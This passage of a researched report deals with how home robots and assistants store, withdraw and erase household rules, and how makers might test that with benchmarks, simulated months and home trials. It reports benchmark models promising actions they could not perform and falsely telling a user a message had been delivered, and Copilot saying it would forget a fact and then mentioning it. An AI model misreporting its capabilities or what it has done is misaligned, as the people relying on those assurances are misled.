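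*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows similar failures in consumer products. A user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact but later mentioned it anyway, because the old chat still contained it. With Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but other replies in the chat still revealed the location. ChatGPT has separate controls for deleting memories, chats, files and data in connected apps, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), so a user can easily miss a copy.

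*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy much like the steps above. When an item is deleted or corrected, the system withdraws everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from the remaining information, and puts an item back into use only after checking it. Six existing memory systems left 70–94% of the affected items in use, while MemoRepair left none, provided that the record of which items were derived from which was complete.

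Rebuilding was much less successful. On the test set that included user preferences, MemoRepair restored only 5% of the repairable items after a deletion, compared with 33% after a correction, which supplies a replacement. So when Ruth withdraws the salt rule, it could help if the robot asked for a replacement, such as "As salty as before, or just a little?"

### Tracing what came from a rule

The robot can trace consequences only if it can identify which earlier information each note depends on. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) cautiously assume that a note depends on everything in the language model's input when it wrote the note. Their system, Linera, encrypts each note with a key calculated from the keys of all those sources. Destroying one source's key makes every note that came from that source unreadable, even in a backup.

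In a test of Linera, researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, had a language model write notes on the conversations, and then deleted the original messages. Somebody with access to all the files and current keys could still recover 70 of the secrets. When each item had its own independent key, 67 were recoverable because the model had copied them into other notes. None were recoverable with Linera.

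The cautious rule also removes many notes that don't contain the secret but were based on a set of messages that included it. If a note draws on *f* messages and the user forgets each message with probability *p*, the note survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. With *p* at 1%, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of the messages removed 73% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time.

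The robot could delete less by guessing which sources mattered. In a smaller test with 35 secrets, an automatic guess at the three most relevant sources removed 56 items instead of 526, but left the topic of three secrets readable. In Ruth's case, a leftover note that mentions salt could be enough for the robot to keep making her soup bland. It would be better for the robot to write each rule from the short exchange that prompted it instead of from a summary of the day. It could then record every source without deleting much of its memory whenever Ruth changes her mind.

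### Removing a preference from a model's weights

| Where the preference is | How to remove it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | Delete a line or restore the old one | Other lines may repeat it |
| Raw history | Delete the messages | Other messages and replies may reveal it |
| Trained weights | Retrain the model or alter its weights | There is no line to find, and other skills may suffer |

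Suppose a remote operator's sessions have taught the robot to fold towels in thirds, and Ruth now wants them in halves. *Machine unlearning* is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned something. In language models, this often hides knowledge instead of removing it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave knowledge that could be recovered by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to damage the model badly. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training restored some of the lost knowledge. This is a particular concern for a home robot because its maker may keep training it on new sessions that include folded towels.

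Newer unlearning methods have longer-lasting effects. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models treated with its method, JensUn, recovered little of the forgotten material, even after retraining on part of it. It also warns that tests with a single question can greatly overstate how much a method has removed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness of earlier methods to changes in the dominant parts of a model's internal representations, which retraining easily reverses. Changes to less prominent parts were harder to reverse.

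Robot models are harder to correct because a habit can involve seeing, understanding and moving. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) worked with OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. When they trained it only to get the unwanted behaviour wrong, it showed less of that behaviour but completed only 40% of its other tasks. The VLA-Forget method edits the parts for vision, language and action, and the connection between them, while also training the model to keep its other skills. With this method, the model completed 78% of tasks and did something unsafe or disallowed in 5% of probes, compared with 12% when the researchers applied the method only to the vision part.

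After Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the edited model to run on smaller hardware, the 5% rose to 8%. A robot that runs its model on board may well need this compression. They do not guarantee erasure, have not tested the method in homes, and expect that repeated requests could gradually make a robot less reliable. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also changes a robot model's weights, but does so to remove recurring errors.

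A maker should therefore keep personal preferences out of the shared weights. If the robot can only learn a preference as a movement, the maker can put it in an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that the robot can switch off. Ruth can then have her towels folded in half without anyone retraining the rest of the model.

### Keeping a withdrawn rule from coming back

A rule can return after a successful rollback. Suppose the robot's summariser starts processing the day's conversations at 10:00 pm, Ruth withdraws the salt rule at 10:01, and the summariser finishes at 10:05. It could then save the rule again if its input didn't include her withdrawal.

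*Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards against this in a voice assistant from Alibaba. Before a delayed background update changes the memory, the system checks for a newer correction and keeps it if there is one. Once a user has rejected a preference, the system can't add it again automatically. A current request overrides stored preferences, and a stated preference overrides an inferred one. The system does all of this without changing the model's weights.

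These are sensible rules that a robot maker could copy, but there is little evidence for them. The assistant's published tests measure how well and how quickly it carries out tasks in a car, and don't cover what it remembers. The ban on automatically re-adding a preference should still let Ruth set the rule again herself.

Benchmarks show why such safeguards matter. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, created Memora, which simulates conversations between an assistant and ten users over a week, a month or three months. In the longest version, each user adds, changes or deletes about 1,170 memories, and nearly a fifth of these operations are deletions. The researchers score each answer for including current information and for leaving out outdated information:

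score = *C* − λ × (1 − *A*), or zero if this is negative

*C* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the share of criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a dinner plan for Ruth should reflect three current wishes and ignore an old no-salt rule. A plan that reflects all three wishes but still leaves out the salt scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. A plan that includes salt but misses one current wish scores only 0.67. A maker who cares about withdrawn rules should therefore check the penalty for outdated facts separately from the total score.

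For the six memory systems Uddin and colleagues tested, the average penalty grew from 18 points in the one-week version to 30 in the three-month version, out of a possible 300. For language models that read the conversations directly, it fell from about 33 to 18, but only because long histories no longer fit into the model's input. The researchers also examined 25 wrong recommendations by the best memory system and attributed 16 to outdated memories. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. The memory systems used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, to write their answers, so newer models may do better.

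### When somebody wants the record erased

The origin record makes rules easier to undo, but it is also personal data about whoever spoke. Under EU data protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase data about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) cover services that understand and carry out voice commands, which seems to include a talking robot. According to *New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection* (Terés and Agustinoy, 2021), unregistered users must also be able to see, correct and erase their data. A plumber who speaks to Ruth's robot once therefore has these rights even without an account.

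Organisations often struggle with requests to erase personal data. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a year of checks by European regulators. The checks covered 764 organisations and revealed several main problems with how they carry out the right to erasure, according to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *Information and Data Protection Commissioner welcomes publication* (2026).

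The robot can resolve much of the conflict by separating a rule from the person who prompted it. Suppose the plumber says, "Keep the cupboard under the sink clear, the pipe drips", and Ruth confirms this as a rule. If he later asks the robot's maker to erase his data, the robot can keep the rule because Ruth confirmed it.

| Who asks for erasure | What the robot erases | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
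| The plumber | His name, voice and words | Ruth's rule about the cupboard, with "a visitor" as its source |
| Leo, or Ana on his behalf | His recordings, his words and rules about him | Rules that Ruth has confirmed for her own rooms |
| Ruth, about the salt | The rule, its history and everything derived from it | A short note not to infer rules about salt, if she agrees |
| Ana, about a rule she proposed for Ruth | Recordings and unrelated remarks | The fact that Ana proposed it, while the rule applies to Ruth |

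Even "a visitor" may identify the plumber if only one person came that week, so the robot should also erase the date. Ana's case is harder because, if she has pressed her mother into a restrictive rule, erasing her name would hide where the rule came from. The right to erasure has exceptions, but it is unclear whether they cover this case, so the maker needs legal advice before relying on one.

The best approach for children and visitors is to collect less. When Leo and the plumber leave, the robot can delete what they said, unless Ruth has confirmed a rule based on it. A nine-year-old can't judge which remarks he will regret at 19, and a plumber is unlikely to know that there is anything to erase.

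### Whether people notice what a robot remembers

All these controls depend on somebody noticing a wrong rule. Studies of ChatGPT suggest that people don't choose most of what it remembers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 96% of memory entries appeared without a detectable command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that 4.6% came from direct commands.

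*What should AI forget?* (2026) reviews research showing that people often have an incomplete idea of what an assistant remembers and misunderstand what deleting data does. One participant interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) hardly noticed when an assistant saved something, and another learned only during the interview that assistants have memories. A third thought detailed controls would probably be overwhelming, but still wanted a way to make an assistant forget particular health symptoms.

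People also want different controls. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, while another preferred an editable list where they could mark entries as outdated or wrong. Little good evidence exists on how often people find and correct a wrong memory, and these studies concern chatbots, whose users at least have a screen.

Ruth may never open a list of rules in an app, so the robot should mention a rule when it first affects something new, for example by saying, "I'm leaving the stock cubes off the order because of the no-salt rule. Is that all right?" On day 9, this would have given her a chance to object before the robot changed her soup. She should also be able to say "stop doing that" at any time, without knowing the rule's name or who proposed it, and have the robot find the rule behind what it has just done.

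## Testing whether the robot stores the right things

Ruth can correct only the false rules she notices, so the maker has to find most storage mistakes before the robot reaches her flat. If the household gives 20 one-off commands a day and the robot wrongly stores 1% of them, it gains 73 false rules in a year (20 × 365 × 0.01).

### Two error rates

Testers need a separate rate for each kind of mistake:

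over-storing rate = one-off commands the robot turned into stored rules / all one-off commands

under-storing rate = standing instructions the robot failed to keep / all standing instructions it should have kept

The second rate leaves out instructions the robot is right to refuse, such as an order to report on Ruth secretly. Testers should count those separately, because otherwise a correct refusal would look like a rule the robot failed to store.

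A single accuracy figure would be misleading. Suppose the household also gives one standing instruction a week, so the robot hears 7,300 one-off commands and 52 standing instructions in a year.

| | Robot with a fairly good storage check | Robot that never stores anything |
|---|---|---|
| Over-storing | 1%, or 73 false rules | 0% |
| Under-storing | 10%, or about 5 lost rules | 100%, or 52 lost rules |
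| Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 99.3% |

The robot that learns nothing gets the higher score, but neither robot is good enough. The other robot stores about 120 rules in the year, 61% of them unwanted, because one-off commands so heavily outnumber standing instructions. Its over-storing rate would have to fall to about 0.07% to bring the unwanted rules down to one in ten.

A robot could also avoid both mistakes by asking about every instruction, so testers should report the number of questions per day next to the two rates.

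### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot handles 300 one-off commands in a test and stores none of them. A robot that wrongly stores an average of 1% of such commands would still have a 5% chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰), so at the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only rates above about 1%. When a test finds no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

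| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | False rules a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 73 |
| 1,825 | 0.16% | 12 |
| 21,900 | 0.014% | 1 |

These limits assume independent trials, and 300 rewordings of "leave the light on" are not independent. For the same reason, Wang and Srivastava compared whole households in their study of a returning illness instead of treating each question as a separate trial. If 300 trials come from ten simulated households, and results within a household have a correlation of 0.1, they give only about as much information as 77 independent trials. Even if the robot never over-stores in the test, its true over-storing rate could still be as high as about 4%.

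Testers should also repeat each run. When Wang and Srivastava gave a model the same prompts twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, its scores for finding objects still differed by 1.9 percentage points on average and by up to 6.3 for a single household.

### Pairs that differ in one thing

A test can show which details the robot responds to by using pairs of instructions that differ only in how long they apply, who gives them or whom they affect.

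| What differs | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ruth: "Leave the hall light on until the electrician has gone." *Obey without storing.* | Ruth: "Leave the hall light on until I tell you otherwise." *Store.* |
| Speaker | Ruth: "From now on, keep the kitchen radio off." *Store.* | Leo, in the same words. *Wait for Ruth to confirm.* |
| Affected person | Ruth: "From now on, wake me at eight on Sundays." *Store.* | Ruth: "From now on, wake Ana at eight on Sundays." *Ask Ana first.* |

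Each test should pair an instruction the robot should store as a permanent preference with a version it should not, and the robot should get credit only if it handles both correctly. A robot that stores everything would then get no credit, because it would get one instruction in every pair wrong.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used this method to test how models apply preferences already in memory. Each of its 1,227 pairs has the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one. Eight models got both situations right in 24–66% of pairs when they chose from four prepared replies, and in 4–18% when they wrote their own.

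The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but models that could choose the right reply clearly didn't always write one themselves. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, its own replies followed the preference in both situations 72–92% of the time. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending the urn, but its own answer told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

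This is another reason to test what the robot does as well as what it chooses. Existing benchmarks cover only parts of the task. Li and colleagues recorded which action a model chose, but nothing was written to memory. Muses-Bench tests authority in offices, and RobotValues tests one choice in one scene.

### A simulated month

Pairs test single decisions, but some mistakes appear only after weeks. A wrongly stored rule about the hall light has no effect until somebody next asks for the lights to go off. The test therefore needs to follow each one-off command with a later situation that would reveal such a rule.

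A simulated month could give the robot 600 one-off commands and a dozen standing instructions from four residents.

| Days | What happens | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The residents give ordinary instructions, and the testers restart the robot twice | One-off commands leave no trace, and standing instructions still hold |
| 11–17 | Ruth has a cold and asks for tea each morning | She gets tea, and her coffee rule stays on file |
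| 18–24 | Ruth recovers and withdraws the no-salt rule | Coffee and salt both return |
| 25–30 | The cold comes back, and Pavel remarks that salt makes ankles swell | The robot suggests tea, and the no-salt rule stays gone |

Wang and Srivastava's simulation has three features worth copying. They fixed everything that would happen in a household before testing any memory system, so every system faced the same events. They drew new days for the second illness instead of replaying the first. They also included objects that the illness should not affect, such as a razor and a towel. In Ruth's month, her nut allergy could serve the same purpose, since neither the cold nor the salt should change it.

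One month has too few standing instructions to give a reliable under-storing rate. Collecting 300 such instructions would take 25 simulated months, preferably with different households.

Testers need a comparison to judge the withdrawal on day 18. When Xie and colleagues tested requests to forget, they made a second version of every conversation, replacing each request with small talk of about the same length, so that a system wouldn't get credit for forgetting something it never stored. Testers can likewise run Ruth's month twice and have her withdraw the rule in only one version. The robot passes if her soup has salt when she withdraws the rule and no salt when she doesn't. If both soups have salt, the robot never learned the rule, and testers can't tell how it handles a withdrawal.

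Pavel's remark about ankles tests whether the summariser writes the rule again on its own. A robot that keeps withdrawn preferences and marks them as retracted, as *HabitusMem* does, may do better here than one that deletes them, because it can compare the remark with the retracted rule.

### Checking the file and the behaviour

Testers should look at the memory file and at what the robot does, because either can be right while the other is wrong.

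| | The robot acts correctly later | The robot acts wrongly later |
|---|---|---|
| **The file is correct** | Pass | The robot didn't find the rule, or an old copy survives in a recipe or shopping list |
| **The file is wrong** | A false rule is waiting for an occasion, or the planner happened to ignore it | The robot stored the wrong thing and acted on it |

Testers need to check both the robot's stored preferences and its behaviour, because a robot can delete the no-salt rule and keep making bland soup, or store "don't let anyone in" and show no sign of it until a visitor arrives. They also need cases in which the robot should use its memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), for example, mixes tasks that require a stored preference with tasks where the preference is outdated or irrelevant, so an assistant can't do well by always using or always ignoring its memory.

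### Six simulated weeks of household life

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed published test of this kind. It had models control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes, with another 210 unscored episodes that give the robot things to remember. The episodes form six separate weeks. Three weeks, with 150 scored episodes each, follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two flatmates. The other three, with 100 each, cover requests that affect several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year.

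In each episode, the model receives a panoramic view from the robot's head and the residents' speech, and issues commands such as searching a room or handing over a cup. Most episodes last two to four simulated minutes. Wherever possible, a program scores the result from the simulator's records. For example, Margaret has called the blue bowl her usual one, and her husband Arthur has called the green one his. When Margaret asks for "my usual bowl", the robot passes only if she is holding the blue bowl at the end.

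Checks like this determine the result of 272 of the 450 episodes in the first three weeks. In another 129, a language model judges the robot's replies against written criteria, and 19 episodes use both methods. In the remaining 30, the language model rates emotional support from 1 to 7, and the robot needs at least a 5 to pass. When three people scored 50 of the written criteria, the language model agreed with the majority on 46.

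The benchmark has an explicit rule against over-storing. A routine needs at least two observations, and a robot fails if it turns a single observation into a habit or applies another person's preference. Two observations is a low threshold, since by the earlier calculation, a second request not to be woken for breakfast justifies asking the user but not yet storing a rule.

The table shows the percentage of episodes that five of the models passed.

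| Model | All six weeks | Several people | Safety | Family customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 77% | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 62% | 83% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3% | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5% | 42% | 56% | 62% |

All the leading models did worst in the week about several people. Kim and colleagues also found that the best models from six companies, one from each, passed an average of 87% of the memory episodes but only 66% of those that required reasoning about what another person knows or believes. In about half of the leading models' failures in these reasoning episodes, a resident was about to act without knowing that someone else had moved an object, and the robot didn't tell them in time. A robot that stores rules also needs to keep track of what each person knows. If Ruth withdraws the no-salt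 rule while Pavel is out, he will go on cooking without salt unless somebody tells him.

The models were good at following unusual customs. Kim and colleagues took 11 episodes and reversed the household's rules, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Seven models had passed these episodes 57 times in total under the original rules, and they passed again in 56 of those cases under the reversed rules. In the one exception, Gemini ran out of model calls after repeatedly searching its memory, so the failure isn't evidence of a bias toward the usual custom. A household with unusual customs can therefore expect a good model to follow them, at least when the rules are in its instructions.

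Two other failures suggest cases for the test plan. Emily, one of the flatmates, asked the robot to make sure she stopped at 10:20. The robot had no alarm or timer, yet all six leading models promised to come and tell her. In another episode, the robot had to fetch a dizzy woman's daughter from the bedroom. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3 called out from too far away, then told the woman that her daughter knew. A robot could make the same mistake when it tells Ruth about a new rule, so testers should check both that the robot spoke and that Ruth heard it.

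The software around the model also greatly affects the pass rate. In the first three weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of episodes with a minimal interface and 80% with better tools, memory search and instructions. A maker therefore can't simply quote the published score of the model it uses.

The benchmark leaves out much of what makes storage hard. It gives the model the name of everyone who speaks, so the robot never has to tell Ana's voice from Ruth's. Most of the residents' reactions are scripted (84% in the runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2). Before each episode, the robot also receives a history in which it always behaved correctly, so if it wrongly brought milk on Monday, Tuesday's history would leave out the mistake.

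Most importantly, a separate model decided what to store in this study. It extracted lasting facts from the history beforehand, and the tested models could only read them. The scores therefore measure how well a robot uses a good memory. A maker could get closer to testing the storage check by plugging in its own memory system, which the benchmark allows.

### What researchers have tested in real homes

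Several studies have put personalised robots or reminder systems in people's homes. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), Xu, Michaelis and colleagues planned reminders with ten families, then left a wheeled robot with eight of them. In *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (2026), Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues asked people who had lived with Amazon's Astro robot where it should wait when idle. In the longest of the robot studies, *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019), Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues had a robot adapt maths games to each child. *ELLA* (2026) is about a storytelling robot for young children, and *Remindful* (2026) is about a tablet-based reminder system for people with dementia.

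| Study | Who took part | How long | What it measured | What was personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight families with school-age children | About four days | Families' opinions, and logs of 77 reminders | A plan agreed before the robot arrived |
| Bryant and colleagues | 84 employees of a technology company | At least two weeks | How well a model predicted good waiting places | Marks that people made on a floor plan |
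| Clabaugh and colleagues | 17 autistic children aged 3–7 | A month | Maths skills and engagement | Difficulty and feedback, which the robot adjusted |
| *ELLA* | Ten children | Eight days | Language learning and fit with family life | Four words that the parents chose beforehand |
| *Remindful* | Two households with dementia | Four and eight weeks | How 1,123 reminders worked in practice | Reminders for each household |

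None of these studies tested whether a robot can tell a one-off command from a standing instruction. Clabaugh and colleagues came closest to testing lasting adaptation, but their robot learned how hard to make arithmetic problems, which taught it nothing about who may set rules for whom. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes another deployment, in which families kept access for about a week to the spreadsheet that held their robot's settings. Families wrote the lasting settings themselves, so there was no need to test whether the robot stored the right things.

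The home studies are still useful for showing what scripts leave out. Within four days, five of the eight families in Xu and colleagues' study had changed their normal schedule. One daughter fell ill, and another family moved dinner to the patio, where the robot had trouble reminding them about their phones. The robot gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother. One boy took his iPad upstairs, possibly to escape reminders about screen time. A robot that learned from his absence might conclude that he had stopped using the iPad.

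Participants in Bryant and colleagues' study disagreed about where a robot should wait. One wanted it close to a wall, out of the way, while another liked to see it in the open. The researchers couldn't tell whether such differences came from people's tastes or from the layout of their homes. If Ruth sent her robot to the wall, it would have the same problem telling whether the instruction reflected her taste or the layout of her home.

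People's impressions of a robot are weaker evidence. For *M2HRI* (2026), Hasan, Lee and colleagues showed 105 people videos of two small humanoids, in sessions of about ten minutes. The 15 who compared robots with and without long-term memory thought the ones with memory were more aware of the user's preferences. But viewers can't tell from a short video whether a robot has also stored things it should have forgotten.

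### Combining simulations and home trials

In a simulation, testers can run thousands of trials and know what Ruth meant in each one, because they wrote her lines. But a simulated Ruth doesn't mumble, change her mind mid-sentence or eat bland soup without complaining. People in real homes do all of this, and testers there have no record of what each person meant.

Short home trials also produce too few instructions. At the rates assumed above, a family gives 80 one-off commands in four days. A robot that wrongly stores 1% of such commands as permanent preferences has a 45% chance of making no such mistake in that time. Eight families would together give only four or five standing instructions, far too few to estimate how often the robot fails to store them.

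A trial in 20 homes over eight weeks would produce about 22,400 one-off commands and 160 standing instructions. Each evening, researchers could pick five instructions at random in each home and ask the speaker, "Did you mean that just for today?" They should pick from everything people said to the robot, because reviewing the list of stored rules with Ruth would reveal false rules but not missing ones. Of the roughly 5,600 answers, only about 40 would concern standing instructions, so the estimate of the under-storing rate would be rough, and a better one would have to come from the simulation.

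The evening questions could also teach people to say "just for today" more often, which would make the robot's task easier than in normal use. Researchers can check for this by asking nothing in some homes until the end, then interviewing each person there once, in private.

When testers find a mistake in a home trial that nobody had scripted, such as the one involving the boy with the iPad, they can add it to the simulated month. They should rerun the whole month after every software update, because a new model or a reworded prompt can change what the robot stores even if nobody has changed the storage check.
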